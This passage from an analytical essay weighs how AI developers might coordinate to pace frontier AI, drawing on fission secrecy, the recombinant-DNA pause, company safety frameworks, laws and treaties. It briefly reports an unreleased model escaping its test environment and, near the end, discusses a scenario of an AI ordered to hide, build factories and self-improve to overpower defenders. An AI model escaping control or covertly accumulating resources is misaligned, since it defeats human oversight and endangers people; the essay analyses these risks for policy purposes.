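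Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and others feared that executives would put profit first. But some executives have publicly shared the employees' fears, so better arguments or different executives may not be enough to solve the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement with more than 1,200 signatures from AI company staff (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) on the day the statement came out has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous.

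The employees who signed the letter quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and did not ask their employers to stop. If executives already share their employees' fears and carry on because of rivals, persuading them further will achieve little. Researchers may therefore have considerable influence within a company and still be unable to get it to stop.

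### Keeping nuclear fission secret

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. A bomb would need a chain reaction, in which each uranium atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

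The plan nearly worked, as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi thought secrecy was wrong in principle but agreed to delay his group's papers. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised their support. But Joliot-Curie's team had already published evidence in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and in April he refused to hold back further results. His team then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which prompted official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

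Joliot-Curie had little sympathy with secrecy and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as his team knew, only two refugees were promoting it. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had also made it look as though the Americans had already announced the discovery. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. This suggests an assurance game, in which better communication might have been enough to change the result.

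A second attempt in 1940 largely succeeded in the United States. The physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government involvement. Smyth stresses in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the arrangement was entirely voluntary.

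Secrecy may have had a large effect on the German project. In the spring of 1940, a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. But the secrecy wasn't complete. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

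The physicists kept important knowledge from a dangerous rival, but they didn't prevent the bomb, which the American government built and used twice in 1945. Their secrecy affected who got the weapon first more than whether anyone would build it.

### Pausing work on recombinant DNA

Biologists once stopped some of their work altogether. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that the experiments might accidentally create new diseases. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the halt was "universally observed".

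In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and decided that paused research on recombinant DNA could resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health issued such guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had a strong reason to follow them because the agency funded much of American biology. The original pause had no such backing and depended on scientists' concern for safety and their reputations, and on their wish to avoid rules written by outsiders.

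The case is good evidence that researchers can sometimes stop dangerous work without a law, but the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Commercial interest had begun but was still small. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, and scientists from companies such as Merck came to Asilomar. Useful products took longer to arrive than people at the conference expected. Berg doubted the same approach would work for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest so often complicates them.

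### How AI differs from the earlier cases

| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Physicists in at least four countries | American physicists and journal editors | A small, mostly academic community | Rival companies in several countries, with investors and governments behind them |
| Commercial stakes | Hopes of nuclear power | Small beside the war | A patent application, but no products | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
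| How a breach would come to light | Publication | Editors saw papers before printing | Colleagues or publication | Perhaps only through a leak |
| Result | Failed | Mostly held in the United States | Held for about seven months | No general pause |

AI developers would give up much more by pausing than the physicists and biologists did. A scientist who holds back a paper mainly risks losing credit, which Breit's committee could partly protect. A company that pauses falls behind its rivals, and nobody can restore its position. If AI kept getting 13 times cheaper each year, a company that stood still for seven months would then pay about 4.5 times as much as its rivals for the same performance.

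An AI company that broke an agreement would also be harder to catch. Breit's rule was about publishing, so any physicist who broke it would do so in public, but an AI company can train a model and use it privately for months. Employees are among the few people who could reveal this, so their willingness to talk could make an agreement between companies easier to enforce, even if they can't stop the work themselves.

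Withholding a result protects people only until someone else finds it. In 1939, French and American groups, working within weeks of each other, independently discovered that fission releases neutrons. AI developers are also at similar stages, so a secret method may not stay secret for long. Researchers might still gain useful time by withholding an unusually dangerous result, but the choice may not be theirs, because they often need their employer's permission to publish anything.

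### When safety research backfires

Researchers can also spread safety by publishing. A cheaper safe method adds to the field's know-how, and if rivals adopt it because it suits them, it also changes what kind of AI the world uses. To have that effect through any of their other options, researchers would first have to persuade a government, an employer or a whole profession.

But safety research could put careless developers ahead if only careful ones adopt the new safeguards and slow down. Even a small delay could grow into a large one, because a developer with better AI attracts more investment and improves faster.

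An example with invented numbers shows how this could increase the danger. Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to lead, and the leader's AI determines the risk of disaster. The risk is 10% if the careful one leads and 40% if the careless one does, or 25% on average. A new safeguard cuts the careful developer's risk to 5% but slows that developer enough to reduce its chance of leading to 30%. The average risk rises to 29.5% because the careless developer is now more likely to lead.

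| Effect of the research | Careful developer's chance of leading | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless one leads | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Costly safeguard, only the careful developer adopts it | 30% | 5% | 40% | 29.5% |
| Cheap safeguard, only the careful developer adopts it | 48% | 5% | 40% | 23.2% |
| Cheap safeguard, both adopt it | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

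With these numbers, a safeguard that only the careful developer adopts lowers the average risk as long as that developer keeps at least a 43% chance of leading. The argument is therefore a serious objection to research that only adds expensive precautions, but a much weaker one to research that makes existing precautions cheaper, as Anthropic's engineers did with their classifiers. Cheaper precautions help careful developers keep up and give careless ones less reason to refuse them.

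Research that only reveals a danger can also help if it persuades governments to require all developers to adopt a safeguard against it. So the argument is partly for combining safety research with political work.

### Safer AI may also arrive sooner

Research that makes safety easier to achieve can also speed up AI development, an effect the table leaves out. A safer model may be more useful, and its sales can pay for the next, more powerful one. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made models much better at following instructions and helped turn them into popular products. Companies would probably have found something similar eventually, so it is hard to estimate how much the safety researchers sped up AI.

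Research that speeds up both safety and capabilities can still be beneficial if it speeds up safety more. If a method brings a safe design forward by a year and dangerous capabilities forward by two months, the world gains ten months to prepare, but it loses ten months if the figures are reversed. Researchers can try to choose projects on this basis, though they often can't predict how commercially useful a method will be.

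Researchers also face a trade-off, because the methods rivals will most readily adopt are those that make AI more useful, and these are also the most likely to speed up AI development. A filter against weapons research adds almost nothing to a model's abilities, so a careless developer has little commercial reason to install one, even if it needs only 1% more computing. But if the filter needs that little, the threat of a modest fine might be enough to change the developer's mind.

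## How much coordination would give developers a choice

Coordination comes in degrees, and more expensive designs need more of it. A modest fine, for example, would not be enough to protect a design that doubles computing costs. The sixth step of the argument leaves out these degrees. In that step, a safe design stays in use only if coordination is strong or the design outcompetes unsafe ones in the market.

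A developer that cares only about money will keep to a rule if

q × F ≥ c,

where c is what it would save by breaking the rule, q is the chance that somebody catches it, and F is what it would then lose in fines, sales or its rivals' cooperation. Inspectors can raise q, and legislators can raise F. A developer that also values safety needs less pressure.

| Form of coordination | Whom it binds | How breaches come to light | What it could support |
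|---|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | Companies that care about their reputation | Staff, customers and journalists notice | Practices that cost little or attract recruits |
| Information sharing | Members of the group | Often they don't | Cheaper safety methods, but no costly design |
| Promises that depend on rivals | The company that makes the promise | Its own reports, or outside evaluators | A costly design, while rivals accept similar costs |
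| Industry standards | Companies that sign up | Audits | A minimum of care, or more if big customers insist |
| National law | Every developer that operates in the country | Audits, inspectors and whistleblowers | A costly design, if regulators can refuse permission |
| Treaty with inspection | Developers in all member states | Inspectors and intelligence services | A very costly design, or a halt |

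Experts seem to think moderate measures would help. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts put the chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These figures are averages of personal judgments, so they are not evidence of how well any particular rule would work.

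### Norms, shared information and voluntary accords

Anthropic has no authority over its rivals, but Amodei (2026) thinks it can influence them through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top.

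He has an interest in believing this, since it helps justify his company's existence, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and admire, such as publishing risk reports. It is less plausible for a design that makes the product much worse, because recruits also want to work on leading models.

Companies can also share what they know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that laboratories could go further by cooperating directly, through joint tests, reports of near misses and shared computing power for safety work. These measures lower c by making safety cheaper, but a company that still finds the cost too high can refuse to pay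 it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Until it does, a company that breaks the accord risks little more than embarrassment.

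Breaches have become easier to see. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators who work on site and talk to employees could discover a secret training run that outsiders would miss. But they can't stop it, and both companies invited them voluntarily.

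### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and both frameworks now take account of what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

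The condition about overall risk leaves a lot of room for judgment. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's model, a second model with the same abilities may add little danger. But the risks of accidents add up. If two unguarded systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%.

OpenAI still applied this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking abilities. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was revising the framework. It also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing, or about 26 days' delay at the average rate of price decline.

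Anthropic's policy changed more. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this version on 24 February 2026, arguing in the new one that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

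The new version pairs recommendations for the whole industry with Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The old promise to pause had never been unconditional, so the change removed less protection than it seemed to.

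Both companies have since slowed down on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by six weeks without an accident forcing it to, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The companies revealed these delays while campaigning for common rules, so they had reason to publicise them. Still, the delays are evidence that a leading company can choose to delay training by at least a few weeks despite competition.

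A promise to relax if rivals relax can have a very different effect from a promise to hold back if rivals hold back. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards from 0 to 10, and two of them, both at 8, promise only to stay one point above the least careful. If the third company is at 3, the other two can drop to 4, and if it falls to 2, they can drop to 3, so the least careful company sets the level for all three. OpenAI's other conditions are supposed to prevent such a slide. A promise to hold back if others do doesn't carry this risk, and in an assurance game it may be enough to get every company to slow down. Sam Altman came close to making such a promise in September, when he told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

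### Finding a common measure

Companies can keep such a promise only if they can tell whether the others are keeping theirs. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces, and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

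perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity without first showing that people can still monitor the model.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that the logarithms add up to −260 for both. If one splits the page into 130 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 7.4 and 3.7. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this, but perplexity still wouldn't measure much of what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because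 OpenAI calculated them on its own private code.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed limits of this kind, arguing that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that they did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had already predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

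### The competition-law obstacle

An agreement between the companies might break the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. A joint promise not to train models above some limit, or to sell only a slower, safer design, looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead also warns that companies may get into legal trouble for sharing commercially sensitive information, such as the timing of their next release.

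Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a case in which a professional society had banned its engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because, under the law, competition is presumed to serve the public, and competitors can't decide otherwise. Companies that lose such cases can owe their victims three times the damage. Felstead thinks the possibility of a lawsuit may deter laboratories even from legal cooperation.

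His proposals include new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. Congress could copy laws that already protect some kinds of cooperation. For example, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit their liability to actual damages. Regulators could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they accept, as Anthropic asked in 2024. They could fairly easily approve joint testing or accident reports, which barely affect what customers can buy. A joint pause would probably need its own law because it directly limits what companies produce.

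If a law set the pace, companies would be obeying the government, not one another. American law also gives competitors wide freedom to lobby together for legislation. This may be one reason company leaders have publicly called for rules instead of agreeing on them among themselves.

Competition law also guards against a cartel that could call its restrictions safety measures while charging more and keeping out newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, accept that producers may have more reason to take precautions when there are few of them. But they also warn of higher prices, excessive influence over regulators, and flaws that could spread through the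 economy if everyone relied on the same few models. Any exemption should therefore name the safety measures it covers and let outsiders check that the companies coordinate on nothing else.

### What current laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's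 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make companies publish and keep their promises, but let them write most of those promises themselves. Under all three, the rival company in the payment example could still sell an agent that installs repairs overnight with nobody watching. A large enough developer of such an agent would have to describe how it manages catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, but it wouldn't have to build a tool or an AI without goals of its own instead.

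The fines are also tiny. A $1 million fine is about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A safe design that reduced its revenue by 1% would cost it $100 million a quarter.

The European Union's AI Act has more force. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. For OpenAI, 3% would be $1.2 billion at the same rate of revenue. If the chance of getting caught were one half, a fine of that size could make it worth spending up to $600 million a year, or 1.5% of revenue, on a precaution. The threat of having to withdraw from the European market could justify a much more expensive precaution.

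The Act also comes closer to prescribing a kind of AI. It bans some manipulative systems and requires that people be able to oversee AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models are mainly about process. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, the risk that a model it uses internally will get round human oversight.

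GovAI notes that company promises like Anthropic's framework served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. A weak norm can therefore become a stronger rule, although the rule may keep the norm's emphasis on documents and tests.

A law requiring developers to get permission would better protect a costly design from competition. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modelled on American aircraft certification. A developer would need approval to train a model above a certain size, and again to release it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it met them. Every developer in the country would face the same burden, so careful developers would no longer lose customers to careless domestic competitors. But a company could still use an unapproved model in secret, and nobody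 yet has tests reliable enough to show that a very capable model is safe.

Federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House could still resist a bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that goes beyond disclosure, with embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

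National law doesn't reach developers abroad, which is one reason Bengio wants international agreements. Past treaties suggest that inspection matters a great deal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

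Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use so much electricity, but inspectors would also have to learn what the chips inside were doing. As training methods improve, smaller sites may be enough for training. For that reason, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would eventually replace computing-power thresholds with capability thresholds, The Decoder reported. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict chip exports, which gives China a reason to suspect that any slowdown is an attempt to keep it behind. As a first step towards cooperation, the two governments plan to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

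### How many developers must join

By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model is 93 days behind the best public closed models. If all the leading closed developers stopped improving their models and everyone else kept up the leaders' old pace, the gap would close in 93 days. A longer pause wouldn't prevent more advanced AI, because somebody else would build it.

The leaders could also slow down without stopping. Let v be their new speed and r the outsiders' speed, both as fractions of the leaders' old speed. If r is greater than v, the outsiders catch up after

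93 / (r − v) days.

| Outsiders' speed | If the leaders stop | If the leaders go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93 days | 186 days |
| 75% | 124 days | 372 days |
| 50% | 186 days | Never |

If outsiders continue at full speed, slowing to half speed produces the same total delay as stopping completely. After 186 days at half speed, the most advanced public AI would be 93 days behind where it would otherwise have been.

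These figures are based on the assumptions that benchmark scores measure the abilities that matter and that the gap between public models is the real gap between developers. If the leaders' private models are further ahead and nobody steals them, the leaders have more time. They may have less time if a closed developer outside the agreement is closer behind them than the open-weight developers are.

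The most uncertain assumption is how fast the outsiders would advance. Some learn from the leaders. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that developers had trained some open models on the output of closed ones. Without new leading models to copy, the outsiders might slow down. But investors might move their money to companies that were still advancing, which would speed the outsiders up.

The leaders can keep using a costly design much longer than they can pause, because a pause shrinks their lead every day, while a design with a fixed disadvantage reduces it only once. If their lead in scores also applies to price, and prices keep falling at the average rate, they could all use a design that costs up to 1.9 times as much for as long as their lead lasted. An agreement among a few companies might protect a moderately expensive design for years, even if it couldn't sustain a four-month pause.

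The number of developers who must join an agreement depends on its purpose. Keeping a safe design on sale requires only the companies that could take most of that design's customers, but if the aim is to prevent a dangerous ability from being developed, everyone who could soon develop it must join.

### Two companies and a cryptographic secret

Anthropic and OpenAI recently acted together on a narrow problem of this second kind. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and they didn't name the algorithms or reveal their methods. Both also brought their own switch to newer standards forward to the first half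 of 2027. The weaknesses don't affect those standards.

This shows that fierce rivals can cooperate quickly when they want the same thing. But cooperation was especially easy here, because neither company had to give up a product or slow its research, and each would suffer if criminals could break the internet's security. The statement is therefore weak evidence that they could agree on a design that would reduce their sales.

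As with fission, the secret may not last long, since two groups have already made the discovery separately. If open-weight models gained the same ability 93 days after the announcement, they would have it by 8 March 2027, before the end-of-June deadline the two companies have set for finishing their own switch. The real gap is probably longer, because Raschka measures the lag from public models, and unreleased models made these discoveries. Even so, defenders may have only months to replace software used all over the world.

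### Outcompeting is not excluding

The sixth step treats winning the market as an alternative to strong coordination. But a product can dominate its market while a few people keep using something else, and with AI a few may be enough for a disaster. In *The second system problem*, dynomight imagines a careful developer whose success in building a perfectly safe AI does not prevent a sloppy developer from then building one that kills everyone.

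How much it helps for a safe design to win most of the market depends on where the danger comes from. If 1,000 operators run unsafe systems, and each has an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% a year. If all but ten of them switch to a safe design, that falls to about 1%. But if one system is powerful enough to have a 20% chance of causing a disaster on its own, the risk stays at least 20% while that system is running, however small its market share.

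One reply is that safe systems would have most of the money, chips and people behind them, and could protect everyone from the rest. They could repair software before attackers found the flaws, watch for new diseases and shut down dangerous machines. Defence works in this way if

a × S ≥ k × U,

where S and U are the resources behind safe and unsafe systems, a is the share of the safe side's resources that goes to defence, and k is the amount of defence needed to counter one unit of attack. If safe systems have 99% of all resources and spend everything on defence, they can hold out even if defence is 99 times as expensive as attack. If they spend 2% on defence, they fail once it is more than about twice as expensive.

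The reply also depends on defenders finding an unsafe system in time. The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a person who orders an AI to hide, build its own factories and improve itself until it can win. Suppose this AI starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every two months, while the defenders double theirs every four. It would match the defenders' resources in a little over two years.

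A commenter on the post objected that if the first side to attack can win easily, a well-meaning group could also strike first and stop anyone else from building such systems. The writer replied that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor is likely to move first. He thought the world might survive for a time if a handful of governments controlled the most powerful systems, as it has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. That would again require an agreement to keep others out.

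The safest designs may also make poor defenders. Dynomight points out that an AI that only answers questions can't stop an attack by itself, and one with deliberately limited abilities may lose to one without them. If safety makes a defender less effective, its owners need a large and lasting lead, or permission to stop other people from building rivals. To stop them, the defender would need access to their networks and the power to shut down their machines. A company can't gain that authority by selling a better product, so somebody would have to grant it, and other countries would have to accept it or be forced to.
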